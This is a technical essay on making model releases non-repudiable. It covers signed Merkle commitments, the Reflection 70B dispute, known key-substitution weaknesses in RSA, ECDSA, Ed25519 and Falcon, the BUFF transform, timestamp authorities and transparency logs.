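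In *OVIG* (2026), a typical case, a provider trains a model for someone else and posts Merkle commitments to its work on a blockchain. After the commitments are posted, the system randomly selects intervals of the training for a committee to check. The scheme assumes that rational participants choose whatever pays best under the settlement rule, so the provider's honesty depends on the penalty. Suppose that cheating saves the provider $1,000, that an audit catches it one time in ten, and that it then loses a $20,000 deposit. The expected loss is $2,000, so cheating doesn't pay. If the provider could disown its commitment in six out of ten of the cases where it is caught, the expected loss would fall to $800, and cheating would pay. *OVIG* explicitly assumes that the commitments are binding and that nobody can alter them on the blockchain. The blockchain also makes them attributable, because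 the sender signs every transaction.

A commitment must also be undeniable when it determines who gets paid. *LLM pretraining*, a 2024 white paper by Macrocosmos, describes a competition on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work in its own currency. Miners train complete language models, upload them to Hugging Face and record the repository and the model's hash on the blockchain under a unique identifier. Validators then download and score the models, and about 96% of the weight that determines the rewards goes to the best one. Because all the models are public, anyone could download the leader and adjust it slightly, so a newer model has to beat an older one by a set margin. Nearly the whole prize therefore depends on who posted a hash and when, and the white paper calls unambiguous ownership a foundational requirement.

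*SAKSHI* (2023), a design for a decentralized AI platform, covers two kinds of dispute: whether a host ran the prescribed model correctly, and whether one model is a clone of another. In the first kind, proof that an answer didn't come from a given model counts against the host only if there is a record, which the host can't deny, that it promised to use that model. Requiring the host's signature on that record also protects the host, because nobody else can produce the signature to fake a promise.

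### Evidence of receipt

A publisher's signature gives the user evidence, but it doesn't help the publisher when a customer takes the file and then refuses to pay, claiming it never arrived. *BNRDT* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes how, in sales of digital goods between strangers, a buyer may deny receiving the goods and a seller may deny sending them. The buyer therefore needs non-repudiation of origin, and the seller needs non-repudiation of receipt.

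*Attestream* (2026), a system by Oda for selling streams of training data, records each delivery in one entry signed by both parties. The provider gives each customer a slightly different copy of the data. The customer signs the copy's hash, the names of both parties and a nonce that prevents reuse. A smart contract checks this signature, and the provider signs the transaction that carries it. Neither party can then deny the delivery, and if the copy leaks, the customer can't claim that the provider added its identifying marks afterwards. When the customer trains a model on the data, it registers a hash of that model, and any later transfer of the model also needs two signatures. A full round costs about $0.13 on the cheaper blockchain networks. The customer can't deny having registered a hash, but the contract can't verify that the hash belongs to a model trained on the data, or to any model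 at all.

One party also has to go first, and the other may not follow through. A publisher who already has the signed receipt can withhold the file, and a customer who already has the file can refuse to sign. In Attestream, the customer downloads each batch before the provider registers the delivery, so a customer who refuses to sign gets one batch for free, and the provider can then stop supplying that customer. Losing one batch is tolerable in a stream of small batches, but losing the whole file is not tolerable in a single sale of a 14 GB model.

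Zhou and Gollmann (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, addressed this problem with a minimally involved trusted third party. In the running example, the publisher encrypts the model and sends the host only the ciphertext, with a signature. The host returns a signed receipt but can't decrypt the ciphertext without the key. The publisher then gives the key to the third party, which makes it public so that the host can decrypt the file. Bella and Paulson, in *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, used a theorem prover to verify that the evidence is valid and the protocol fair. But Kim, Park and Baek, in *Improving Fairness and Privacy of Zhou-Gollmann's Fair Non-repudiation Protocol*, pointed out that the outcome still depends on the publisher, who may never submit the key. Neither side then has complete evidence, but the host has signed a receipt and doesn't know how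 long to wait.

Publishing the key also lets anyone who recorded the ciphertext read it, which would be a serious flaw for a private model. Jin and colleagues describe older protocols that avoid the third party by releasing the key in fragments or by mixing the real key with fake ones. These protocols are slower, and the recipient still has some advantage because it can stop responding once it has what it needs. Their own scheme replaces the third party with a smart contract.

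A publisher that gives its model away seldom needs receipts. But it might want one from a host that licenses the model, so that the host can't later deny receiving the version with the security fix.

### The dispute over Reflection 70B

In early September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and called it the best open-source model in the world. VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the released weights scored no better on a standard benchmark than the older Llama 3, and well below Llama 3.1. Shumer replied that something had gone wrong in the upload to Hugging Face and that the company's internal version was better.

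Artificial Analysis then got access to a private API (a connection to a model running on someone else's servers). The results were much better but still fell short of the original claims. In a statement reposted by the Hugging Face user Enigrand, the firm said it was "not able to independently verify exactly what we were testing". It also found that newer weights on Hugging Face performed significantly worse than the API. The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* reported that users had found signs that the API was sometimes calling another company's model. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive ran the API, denied this.

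About a month after the launch, Chaudhary published weights, training data and code, along with a post-mortem in which he attributed some of the inflated scores to a bug in the evaluation code. According to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post mortem report* (2024), the release didn't satisfy the sceptics. One Reddit user pointed out that Chaudhary could have spent the month training a new model to reproduce the odd behaviour people had seen in the API.

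A signed and dated commitment to the internal version, made at the launch, would have answered that objection. If the October weights matched it, nobody could have trained them after the launch. It would also have tested the story about the upload within minutes, because a damaged copy on Hugging Face wouldn't match and a corrected one would. This only works if the signer hashes the files on the machine that serves the model, because a signature on the damaged copy would be valid but commit to the wrong model.

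The commitment would not have shown what the API was running. Differences in behaviour are weak evidence of a different model, since hosts can run the same weights with different software and precision. Simon Willison notes that even knowing the precision a host uses may not be enough to predict how well a model performs there. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the user and the server jointly sign a Merkle root covering all of a user's chats. This would have helped a little by replacing disputed screenshots with evidence of what the API returned. It still would not have identified the model behind the answers, and no signature could have corrected the benchmark scores.

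Nobody in this affair disputed whose model it was, so the missing evidence mostly concerned which exact bytes made up the model and since when. The signature would have mattered for deciding who was responsible for what. Chaudhary said Shumer had no access to the API's code or servers, and a commitment signed by Chaudhary alone would have recorded which model he was promising to serve.

### The case for deniability

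A signature that convinces everyone is also permanent evidence against the person who made it. A researcher might want to release a model that a government or an employer would punish them for. A company might want to assure one outside tester that a pre-release file is genuine, without giving the tester proof that would also convince a competitor or a journalist if the file leaked. If every commitment must be undeniable, some of them will publish nothing, or publish without any commitment, and users will be worse off.

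Cryptographers have built signatures for such cases. A designated-verifier signature convinces only one person, whom the signer chooses. This usually works because the chosen verifier could have produced the same signature, so it doesn't convince anyone else. The tester would know that the file came from the company but couldn't prove it. This puts the tester in much the same position as the holder of a shared key, except that the two parties don't need to share a secret first.

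An undeniable signature, which David Chaum and Hans van Antwerpen invented in 1989, requires the signer's help each time someone verifies it. The signer has a private number x and a public key y = g^x, and signs a digest d, encoded as a group element, by computing z = d^x. An outsider can't tell whether z is correct. To find out, a verifier picks random numbers a and b and sends c = d^a · g^b. The signer returns c^x, and the verifier checks that

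c^x = z^a · y^b.

In the full protocol, the signer masks the answer until the verifier reveals a and b, so the exchange leaves no transcript that would convince a third person. A second protocol lets the signer show that a signature is not theirs. Despite the name, the signer can avoid being held to an undeniable signature by refusing to take part, but if they do take part, they can't lie about whether the signature is theirs.

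Both kinds of signature protect the publisher but disadvantage the user. If the model has a backdoor, the user may be certain where it came from and still be unable to prove it to the arbiter. An arbiter with enough power could order the publisher to run the protocol and treat a refusal as an admission. A smart contract could get a similar result by taking the publisher's deposit if the publisher doesn't respond in time. But a publisher that agrees to such terms gives up most of the deniability it wanted.

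For many anonymous publishers, a pseudonymous key is a better answer. Non-repudiation ties a commitment to a private key, which need not be linked to a legal name. A researcher can publish under the same key for years without revealing who holds it. Users can check that the same party signed the first version and the fifth, provided the signature scheme prevents others from making a second key that fits the same signature. If the researcher has locked a deposit under the key, a contract can take the deposit without the researcher being identified. Miners on Bittensor already earn rewards under such identifiers.

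The owner of a pseudonym with no deposit and no reputation has little to lose, though, and can abandon it after one bad release and start again with a new key. The user would have undeniable evidence against an abandoned key, and a court would first need to find out whose it was. The researcher also takes a risk that grows with time. If anyone links the key to the researcher, every release signed with it can immediately be traced to them, including the old ones. Using a new key for each release limits the damage, but the researcher can't build a reputation that way.

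## Signatures strong enough to prove origin

The standard definition of a secure signature doesn't rule out someone creating a second public key that fits an existing signature, and some widely used schemes allow it. The publisher also has to sign a statement of what the signed bytes represent, because even a perfect signature on 32 unexplained bytes leaves their meaning open to dispute.

### What to sign

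A signature on the root alone shows that somebody with the private key signed those 32 bytes, but not what they meant by it. The publisher should instead sign a statement with several fields:

statement = (format version, root, signer's key, model name, model version, role).

Leaving out any of the fields creates an ambiguity that somebody can exploit.

| Missing field | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
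| Signer's key or identity | A rival copies the statement word for word, signs it and presents it as a description of its own model. |
| Model name | The publisher signs a small internal test model, and a host offers it as the publisher's main product, with a genuine signature. |
| Model version | A host keeps serving version 1.0, which has a known backdoor, as version 1.1. |
| Role | A company that only converted the weights to a smaller number format claims to have trained the model, or gets the blame for its training data. |
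| Format version | The publisher says the 32 bytes are the digest of a manifest, and the user says they are a Merkle root over 10 MB chunks. |

The role can be "trained", "distributed" or "converted". A hub that signs as a distributor attests only that it passed on the file it received. A converter changes the file's bytes and therefore its root, so its statement should also give the root of the original file.

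The format version fixes the hash function, the chunk size and the rules for paths. It should begin with a label that no other protocol uses, such as `model-commitment-v1`. Suppose the publisher uses the same key to log in to a website by signing a random 32-byte challenge from the site. A malicious website could send the root of a backdoored model instead. Without the label, the publisher's reply would be a valid signed commitment to that model.

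The encoding must also keep the fields apart. If the software joins them directly, the name `atlas` with version `12.0` gives the same string as the name `atlas1` with version `2.0`. Writing each field's length before it prevents this.

The OpenSSF format doesn't have a place for all of these fields yet. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced it in June 2025, they listed the model version and the sources of training data among the details still to be added. Until then, a publisher can write the missing fields to a small file in the model directory, where the manifest will cover them. The fields help only if the verifier reads them and, in particular, compares the key named in the statement with the key it is using to check the signature.

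### The unforgeability game

Cryptographers define the basic security of signatures by a game, which Brendel, Cremers and colleagues, in *The Provable Security of Ed25519*, set out as follows. A challenger generates a key pair (pk, sk) and gives the adversary the public key. The adversary may ask for signatures on as many messages as it likes, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. It then outputs a message m\* and a signature σ\*, and wins if

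Verify(pk, m\*, σ\*) accepts and the challenger never signed m\*.

A signature scheme is *existentially unforgeable under chosen-message attack* if every efficient adversary that can obtain signatures on messages of its choice has only a negligible chance of forging a signature on a new message. An attacker who has collected the publisher's signatures on fifty earlier releases therefore can't feasibly sign a backdoored model in the publisher's name.

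*Strong* unforgeability also rules out new signatures on old messages. The original version of Ed25519, a popular elliptic-curve scheme, lacks this property. Half of each signature is a number S, and adding a constant L to S gives a different valid signature. The best-known attack of this type hit the Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox. As Brendel and colleagues describe it, the recipient of a payment altered the signature before the blockchain recorded it, then claimed that the payment had failed. The sender looked for the exact signature, didn't find it and paid again. For models the damage is usually smaller, because the altered signature still ties the same signer to the same statement. But a hub that blocks withdrawn releases by the hash of their signature files would fail to block the altered copy.

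The game has only one key pair, generated by an honest party, so it does not cover a rival who makes a new key to fit an old signature, or a publisher who deliberately chooses a strange key. Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues (2021), in *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures*, studied three further properties that address such cases: exclusive ownership, message-bound signatures and non-resignability.

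### A second key for the publisher's signature

A scheme has *exclusive ownership* if nobody can make one signature verify under two different public keys. In the strictest version of the game, the adversary outputs a signature σ, two keys and two messages, and wins if

pk₁ ≠ pk₂, Verify(pk₁, m₁, σ) accepts and Verify(pk₂, m₂, σ) accepts.

The messages may be the same or different, and the adversary may choose both keys. A weaker version protects only signatures that an honest signer has made.

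RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, fails even the weaker version. An RSA public key consists of a modulus n, which is the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. The private key is an exponent d that undoes e. To sign a digest m, the publisher computes s = m^d mod n, and anyone can check that s^e mod n = m. (Real signatures add padding to the digest first.)

Suppose the publisher picks the primes 61 and 53, so that n = 3233, with e = 17 and d = 2753. If the digest of its statement is 65, the signature is

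s = 65^2753 mod 3233 = 588,

and the user confirms that 588^17 mod 3233 = 65.

A rival can claim this signature without finding the publisher's primes by choosing a different key under which 588 still verifies for 65. Ayer (2015), in *Duplicate Signature Key Selection Attack in Let's Encrypt*, gives a trivial solution that sets the exponent to 1 and the modulus to s − m. Here the modulus is 588 − 65 = 523, and 588 mod 523 = 65. The key is absurd, but the Go programming language's RSA library accepted such keys at the time.

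A more careful rival makes a key that any library would accept. It picks its own primes, 47 and 83, which give the modulus 3901, and looks for an exponent e′ such that

588^e′ mod 3901 = 65.

Finding such an exponent is normally infeasible for large numbers, but the rival can choose primes that make it easy. Modulo 47, the equation holds if e′ leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 23. Modulo 83, it holds if e′ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 41. The smallest odd number that meets both conditions is 1571, and the matching private exponent is 1413. The publisher's signature, 588, is now valid under the rival's key (3901, 1571). The rival can also sign new messages with the private exponent, so it would pass if the arbiter asked it to prove that it holds the private key.

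At real key sizes, the rival picks primes p for which p − 1 is a product of small factors, so the search for the exponent splits into many easy searches. Only the exponent looks unusual, since most RSA keys use 65537.

In a model release, this attack lets the rival claim the publisher's date. Suppose a researcher posts a signature on a public bulletin board in March, without a name or key, and the model becomes famous in September. If the rival signed the model then, its signature would date from September, but by making a key that fits the researcher's signature, it can claim the March entry. It can also make the key using the digest of a different statement, so that the researcher's signature appears to cover the rival's own model.

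Putting the signer's key in the statement makes this much harder. The rival needs the digest to choose its new key, but the digest now depends on that key.

### The Let's Encrypt case

In 2015 this weakness nearly compromised the certificates that browsers use to recognize websites. Let's Encrypt is an automated certificate authority, which means it vouches for which public key belongs to which website. To get a certificate, a website's owner had to prove control of the domain. One way was to sign some data with their account key, publish the signature in the domain's DNS records (the internet's directory of names) and send the same data to Let's Encrypt. The server checked the signature with the account key and looked for the same signature in the DNS. Only the owner can edit those records, so the designers assumed that a match proved control.

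But old signatures stayed in the DNS. An attacker could open an account, request a certificate for someone else's domain and receive new data to sign. The attacker could then make a new RSA key under which the owner's old signature was valid for the new data, and register that key with the account. The server would find the old signature in the DNS, verify it with the attacker's key and accept it as proof that the attacker had put it there.

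Andrew Ayer reported the flaw on 11 August 2015. According to Wong's *The Let's Encrypt duplicate signature key selection attack*, this was six weeks before major browsers were due to start trusting Let's Encrypt. The organization quickly stopped users from starting a check with one key and finishing it with another. It then redesigned the check so that owners publish a hash of their account key and a random token instead of a signature, and switched off the old method in November. As Ayer notes, the attack did not break RSA, since unforgeability does not guarantee that a signature identifies its key. A model registry would repeat the mistake if it stored signatures without their public keys and credited each model to whoever presented a key that verified the signature.

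### One signature for a clean and a backdoored file

With *message-bound* signatures, nobody can produce a key and a signature that are valid for two different messages. The adversary wins the game by outputting pk, σ and two messages such that

m₁ ≠ m₂, Verify(pk, m₁, σ) accepts and Verify(pk, m₂, σ) accepts.

This property protects the user from the publisher, because honest signers have no reason to look for such a key.

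Some versions of Ed25519 allow the attack with almost no effort. An Ed25519 public key is a point A on an elliptic curve, and a signature is a pair (R, S), where R is a point and S is a number. The verifier checks that

8S·B = 8R + 8H(R, A, m)·A,

where B is a fixed point that everyone uses. The message m appears only in the last term. A few points on the curve have low order, meaning that multiplying them by 8 gives zero. If the publisher chooses one of them as its public key, the last term vanishes. It can then pick any S, set R = S·B, and get a signature that is valid for every message.

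The publisher could show an auditor this signature with the clean 14 GB model and give the user the same signature with a backdoored one. If the user complains, the publisher can claim that it signed only the clean file. The arbiter can see that the key is defective, but can't tell who attached the signature to the backdoored file, because anyone could have. Ed25519's original designers knew about these keys and didn't consider them a problem. That is reasonable if signers are honest, but not if the signature is supposed to be evidence against the signer.

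ECDSA, the elliptic-curve scheme that Bitcoin made famous, allows a subtler version in which the key looks normal. An ECDSA signature is a pair (r, s). The signer picks a secret number k, takes r from the horizontal coordinate of the point k·G, where G is a fixed point, and computes s = (h + r·d)/k, where h is the digest and d is the private key. A dishonest publisher prepares both statements first, with digests h₁ and h₂, then picks k and chooses its private key to be

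d = −(h₁ + h₂)/(2r).

Substituting this gives s = (h₁ − h₂)/(2k) for the clean file and −s for the backdoored one. The points k·G and −k·G have the same x-coordinate, so the verifier accepts the pair (r, s) for both files.

Checking the public key alone wouldn't reveal this trick, but anyone who sees both statements can compute d from the formula and confirm that it matches the public key. An honestly chosen key would almost certainly not satisfy the formula, so a match would give the arbiter strong evidence that the publisher planned both statements before making the key. The trick fails if the statement contains the public key, because the publisher then can't compute h₁ and h₂ before choosing d.

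### Signing a statement without seeing it

*Non-resignability* means that someone who has the publisher's signature but not the message can't produce a signature on that message under another key.

RSA lacks this property too. Suppose the publisher posts only its signature, 588, and plans to reveal the statement at the launch. A rival raises 588 to the power 17, gets the digest 65 and signs that digest with its own key. When the publisher reveals the statement, the rival already has a valid signature on it and can claim to have known about the model before the launch.

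With ECDSA, the rival can't recover the digest from the signature, but it can compute the point h·G and use that to make a new public key. The rival won't know the matching private key, so an arbiter could expose it by asking for a fresh signature.

Non-resignability matters only while the statement is secret, because anyone can sign a public statement with their own key. Naming the publisher's key in the statement exposes re-signed copies, just as it exposes copied commitments.

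### Adding one digest

Cremers and colleagues proposed a way to add all three properties to any unforgeable scheme. They call it the BUFF transformation, for "beyond unforgeability features". The signer hashes the message together with its public key, signs the result and appends the hash to the signature:

h = H(m ‖ pk), σ\* = (Sign(sk, h), h).

The verifier recomputes h from the message and the key, compares it with the appended copy and then checks the signature on it.

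Exclusive ownership follows from the collision resistance of H. Suppose the same σ\* is valid for (m₁, pk₁) and (m₂, pk₂) with different keys. Then the appended h equals both H(m₁ ‖ pk₁) and H(m₂ ‖ pk₂), which is a collision. The same argument shows that a signature valid for two different messages under one key would also give a collision. A publisher who already relies on collision resistance for its commitment needs no new assumption for these two properties.

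Both parts of the transformation are necessary. Cremers and colleagues compared simpler fixes that Thomas Pornin and Julien P. Stern had proposed in 2005. Appending only H(m) ties the signature to the message but not to the key, while appending only H(pk) ties it to the key but not to the message. Signing H(m ‖ pk) without appending it fails against weak keys, such as the low-order points of Ed25519, under which a signature can verify for any message. *The Role of Message-Bound Signatures for the Beyond UnForgeability Features* (Düzlü and Struck, 2024) later showed that this last fix, which avoids lengthening the signature, is enough for most purposes if the scheme already has message-bound signatures. The paper also presents an attack on one scheme, UOV, in which the adversary chooses both keys.

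The signature grows by one digest, which is 64 bytes in the paper's comparison, so a Falcon signature goes from 1,280 to 1,344 bytes. A publisher can get nearly the same effect with ordinary tools by naming its key in the statement and always recording the statement's digest with the signature.

However, the transformation doesn't make a weak key safe to accept. If the publisher's Ed25519 key is a low-order point, each transformed signature is valid for only one statement, but anyone can still forge a signature on any other statement. The publisher could then disown everything signed under that key. A user who wants evidence has to reject such keys when downloading the model, because rejecting them once there is a dispute is too late.

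The claim about non-resignability was wrong as originally stated. The definition gave the adversary some side information about the hidden message, provided that the message stayed hard to guess. *On the (In)Security of the BUFF Transform* (Don, Fehr and colleagues, 2024) showed that no choice of hash function can achieve the property under this definition, because the side information can itself be a signature on the message under a second key, which the adversary only has to hand over. Cremers and colleagues restricted the definition in October 2023, after Don and colleagues had pointed out the flaw, so that the side information must be independent of the message. Don and colleagues also proved that a salted version of the transformation satisfies a slightly weaker definition if the hash function behaves like a random one.

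This flaw matters little for a model publisher. The attack needs a helper who knows the statement and has already signed it with the rival's key, and no signature scheme can stop people from sharing secrets. The flaw also didn't affect exclusive ownership or message-bound signatures, which matter more in a dispute over a released model.

### Comparing the schemes

The table shows which schemes have the three properties when the signer does not add its key to the statement. "Non-resignable" refers to the corrected definition.

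| Scheme | Exclusive ownership, honest signer | Exclusive ownership, dishonest signer | Message-bound | Non-resignable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | No | No | Yes, if the verifier checks the padding strictly | No |
| ECDSA | No | No | No | No |
| Ed25519, original and IETF versions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ed25519, LibSodium version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ML-DSA (Dilithium) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
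| Falcon, as submitted to NIST | No | No | Yes | No |
| FN-DSA, the planned standard for Falcon | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected |

The versions of Ed25519 differ mainly in what the verifier checks. The IETF version rejects values of S that are too large, which makes the scheme strongly unforgeable. The widely used LibSodium library also rejects low-order points. Brendel and colleagues proved that these checks are enough for exclusive ownership and message-bound signatures, even if the signer is dishonest. Signing is the same in every version, so whether a signature counts as good evidence can depend on which library the arbiter uses. The parties should agree on the verification rules in advance or name them in the format version.

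ECDSA's lack of exclusive ownership is less dangerous than RSA's. Anyone can compute two public keys that match a given signature and digest, and some blockchains use this to save space by leaving out the sender's key. But a rival normally doesn't learn the private key that goes with the second public key, so they can't sign anything new with it.

Dilithium and Falcon are lattice-based schemes designed to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA and both elliptic-curve schemes. Dilithium hashes the public key with the message and includes a digest in the signature, so it had all three properties from the start. NIST (2024) standardized it as ML-DSA, one of its first three post-quantum standards.

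Falcon, as submitted, left the public key out of the hash. Its public key is a polynomial h, and its signature contains a random salt r and a short polynomial s₂. The verifier hashes the salt and message to a polynomial c, computes

s₁ = c − s₂·h,

and accepts if s₁ and s₂ are both short. A rival can take the publisher's signature and choose the public key h′ = c/s₂. Then s₁ = c − c = 0, which is as short as possible, so the verifier accepts. This works whenever s₂ has an inverse, which Cremers and colleagues estimate at 92% or 96% of the time, depending on the size of the key. The rival can also compute c from a different statement, which makes the publisher's signature appear to cover a model that the publisher has never seen. As with ECDSA, it gets only a public key, so it can't go on to sign with it.

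NIST plans to fix this in the standard. Perlner's *FIPS 206 Status Update* lists the BUFF transformation among the features that FN-DSA will share with NIST's other two post-quantum signature standards. But wolfSSL's *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization* reported in August 2026 that NIST had not published a draft. Software that supports "Falcon" today may therefore follow the older design, so a publisher who uses it should put the public key in the statement.

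Falcon's main advantage is its short signatures, which hardly matter next to a 14 GB file. Even a large SPHINCS+ signature of 29,792 bytes, from a scheme built only from hash functions, would make the download only about 0.0002% larger. Size matters when a blockchain has to store the signature. Algorand, for example, has offered accounts that sign with Falcon since August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Algorand's 2027 Quantum Goal Extends Beyond Account Signatures* (2026).

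A publisher choosing a scheme must now also consider how long the signature needs to last. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve schemes at all approved key sizes after 2030. Lattice schemes such as ML-DSA and Falcon also carry some uncertainty. In November 2026 Anthropic published a faster quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem they rely on. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the gain appears only at sizes far above those in the standards, and NIST (2026) remains confident in the standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, recommends the highest security level an application can support and encourages combining schemes based on different mathematics.

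A publisher could sign the same model release statement with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA. The statement should name both keys and require both signatures, since otherwise an attacker who breaks one scheme can forge that signature and omit the other.

### Whose key it is

Even the best scheme shows only that someone with a certain private key signed the statement. The user still has to connect the key to a person or organization, which always requires trusting someone. The OpenSSF format supports options including bare keys, certificates and logins.

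A *bare key* is a public key that no third party has vouched for, so the user has to get it from a source they trust, such as the publisher's website, a printed paper or an earlier release. If an attacker controls that source when the user first looks, the user will accept the attacker's key. If the publisher later denies that the key was ever its own, the user needs evidence that the publisher had used or announced it. A publisher can make such a denial implausible by announcing the same key in many places and using it for years. A self-signed certificate, in which the key holder vouches for its own name, looks more official but adds no independent evidence.

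To issue an ordinary *certificate*, a certificate authority checks the publisher's identity and signs a statement that a particular key belongs to a particular name for a limited period. The user no longer needs to know the publisher's key, but has to trust the authority to check properly and not to issue false certificates. The authority usually asks applicants to prove that they hold the private key. The rival in the RSA example could do that, so a certificate is no substitute for exclusive ownership.

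Many companies run their own certificate authority. The certificates it issues work well for employees, but are weaker evidence for an outsider in a dispute with the company. The company could have issued a certificate in a former employee's name, and the arbiter would have only the company's records to check.

A *ledger address* identifies an account on a blockchain and is often a shortened hash of a public key. Like any pseudonymous key, it connects a publisher's releases to each other without a certificate authority, but the user has to trust the network to keep its records intact. The link to a person usually comes from outside the blockchain, such as a notice on the publisher's website. Someone other than the publisher may also control the key. If an exchange manages the account, the exchange's software signs, and several people may have been able to start the transaction.

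*Sigstore* lets publishers sign with a login instead of a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method as the default for models. The publisher's software makes a new key pair, and the publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. The provider issues a token that confirms the login, using the OpenID Connect standard. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new key to the account's name. The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model. The software signs the manifest, records the signature and certificate in a transparency log (a public, append-only record), and can then delete the private key.

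To verify the model, the user gives the tool the signer identity they expect and the provider that should have confirmed it. The tool checks the signature, the certificate and the proof that the log contains the entry. The certificate will usually have expired by then, but the log entry lets the tool check that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

The publisher has no long-term private key to lose, which removes a common excuse for denying a signature. But whoever controls the publisher's account can sign in its name, which may include a thief with the password and could include a dishonest employee of the identity provider. The user also has to trust Sigstore's certificate authority to issue certificates only for genuine tokens, and the log's operator not to hide or alter entries. The log offers some protection, because the publisher can check it for entries under its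 own name and object to any it didn't make. A publisher that never checks will learn of a false entry only when somebody relies on it.

If an automated training pipeline signs the model, the certificate names the pipeline rather than a person, and anyone allowed to change or start the pipeline could have caused the signature. This may be enough for a company, which is answerable for its pipeline. In a loose collaboration of volunteers, perhaps nobody is answerable, so a named member should sign as well.

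## Proving when a model was committed

A valid signature doesn't prove when it was made, because the signer chooses what date to write in the statement. A dishonest publisher can write a false date, and so can a rival who wants to appear to have committed to the model before the publisher did.

### Backdated signatures and stolen keys

The date of a commitment matters most after the private key leaks. Suppose the publisher signs and releases the 14 GB model on 3 March, and a user finds a backdoor in July. The publisher then says that a thief stole its key in June and must have signed the backdoored file. This could be true, since a thief could write "3 March" in the statement. It could also be an excuse, which the publisher can strengthen by posting its own private key on a public forum. Anybody could then sign and backdate a statement, so even a signature with an old date might not be the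 publisher's.

If someone other than the publisher recorded that the signature existed on 3 March, a thief who got the key in June can't have made it. The thief's signatures can only get timestamps from June onwards. The arbiter can therefore accept signatures with timestamps from before the leak and treat the rest as doubtful. Anyone who holds a signature can have it timestamped without the publisher's help, and a careful user does so on the day of the download.

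The timestamp should cover the signature, not just the model. Sigstore recommends this and calls it countersigning. A timestamp on the model's digest alone would show that the file existed in March, but a thief could still have added the signature in June.

A publisher in trouble can also backdate the theft by claiming that someone stole the key in February without anyone noticing. No timestamp can refute this, but the parties can agree in advance on how long a signer has to report a stolen key. In *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, the internet standard also known as RFC 3161, Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) leave that period to a non-repudiation policy and warn that a signature may not count as final until the period ends. If the period is 30 days, a user who downloads the model on 3 March has firm evidence from 2 April. A longer period is fairer to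 real victims of theft, but users have to wait longer.

A timestamp shows only the latest date a statement could have been made. To show that it was not made before a certain time, the signer can include a value nobody could have predicted before then, such as the hash of the newest Bitcoin block.

### Timestamp authorities

A timestamp authority is a service that signs a hash together with the current time. The publisher hashes its signature and sends the hash with a nonce. The authority checks only that the hash has the right length for its algorithm, then returns a token containing the hash, the time, a serial number and the nonce. It signs the token with a key it uses only for timestamps. The authority never receives the model, and the token doesn't name the requester. The exchange normally takes a few seconds at most.

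To use the token as evidence, the arbiter follows the steps that Adams and colleagues set out. The arbiter verifies the token, confirms that it covers this signature, and reads the time from it. The publisher's certificate must have been valid at that time, and if the publisher revoked it, the revocation must have come after the timestamp.

*Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better. This is enough for most disputes, but if two rivals register within moments of each other, it may be impossible to tell from their time-stamp tokens who was first. The order can be established only if the times differ by more than the combined margins of error, or if one authority issued both tokens and guarantees their order.

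The tokens are reliable only if the authority is honest and its key is secure. A corrupt authority can backdate a token. A thief who gets the key can issue tokens for any past date, so even the honest tokens lose their value. Adams and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the damage: the authority can keep an audit trail of every token it issued, or the user can get a second token from a different authority. A second token is easy to get and doesn't rely on the failed authority's records. If an authority merely closes down, its old tokens stay valid as long as the revocation notice gives a reason other than theft. If the notice gives no reason, every token becomes invalid.

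### Transparency logs

A transparency log keeps its entries in a Merkle tree and adds new ones only at the end. The operator periodically signs a *checkpoint* containing the number of entries and the current root. When the publisher submits its signature, it gets back the same kind of inclusion proof used for a chunk of a model. In a log with 20 million entries, the proof has at most 25 digests, or 800 bytes.

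An inclusion proof doesn't reveal whether the operator has since rewritten the log. For that the user needs a *consistency proof*, which shows that an older version of the log is the beginning of a newer one. Suppose the user saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has six. The new root is

root₆ = H(0x01 ‖ root₄ ‖ d₅₆),

where d₅₆ is the digest that covers the fifth and sixth entries. The operator sends d₅₆, and the user combines it with the saved root₄ and compares the result with the new checkpoint. If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, the two would not match, unless it had found a collision. For other sizes the proof needs more digests, but even in a very large log it stays short.

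The log also puts entries in order without a clock. If it is consistent, entry 1,000 was added before entry 2,000, whatever times the operator attached to them. Someone who saved a checkpoint on 5 March can testify that every entry it covers existed by that day.

The operator still has one serious way to cheat, which is to keep two logs and show one to the user and the other to everybody else. Each log is consistent with its own past, so neither audience notices. The usual defence is to have outside *witnesses*, who remember the last checkpoint they saw and sign a new one only after checking that it extends the old one. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these extra signatures, has clients verify a quorum of them before trusting an inclusion proof. With five witnesses and a quorum of three, any two quorums share at least one witness, so the operator can't get both logs signed unless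 at least one witness is dishonest. With a quorum of four, at least three witnesses would have to be dishonest. But the higher quorum also makes the log easier to interrupt, since it stops if two witnesses go offline.

The software also has to count confirmations correctly. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834*, versions of the sigstore-go library before 1.2.0 counted them per entry instead of per log, so a user who required several independent logs could end up relying on a single compromised one.

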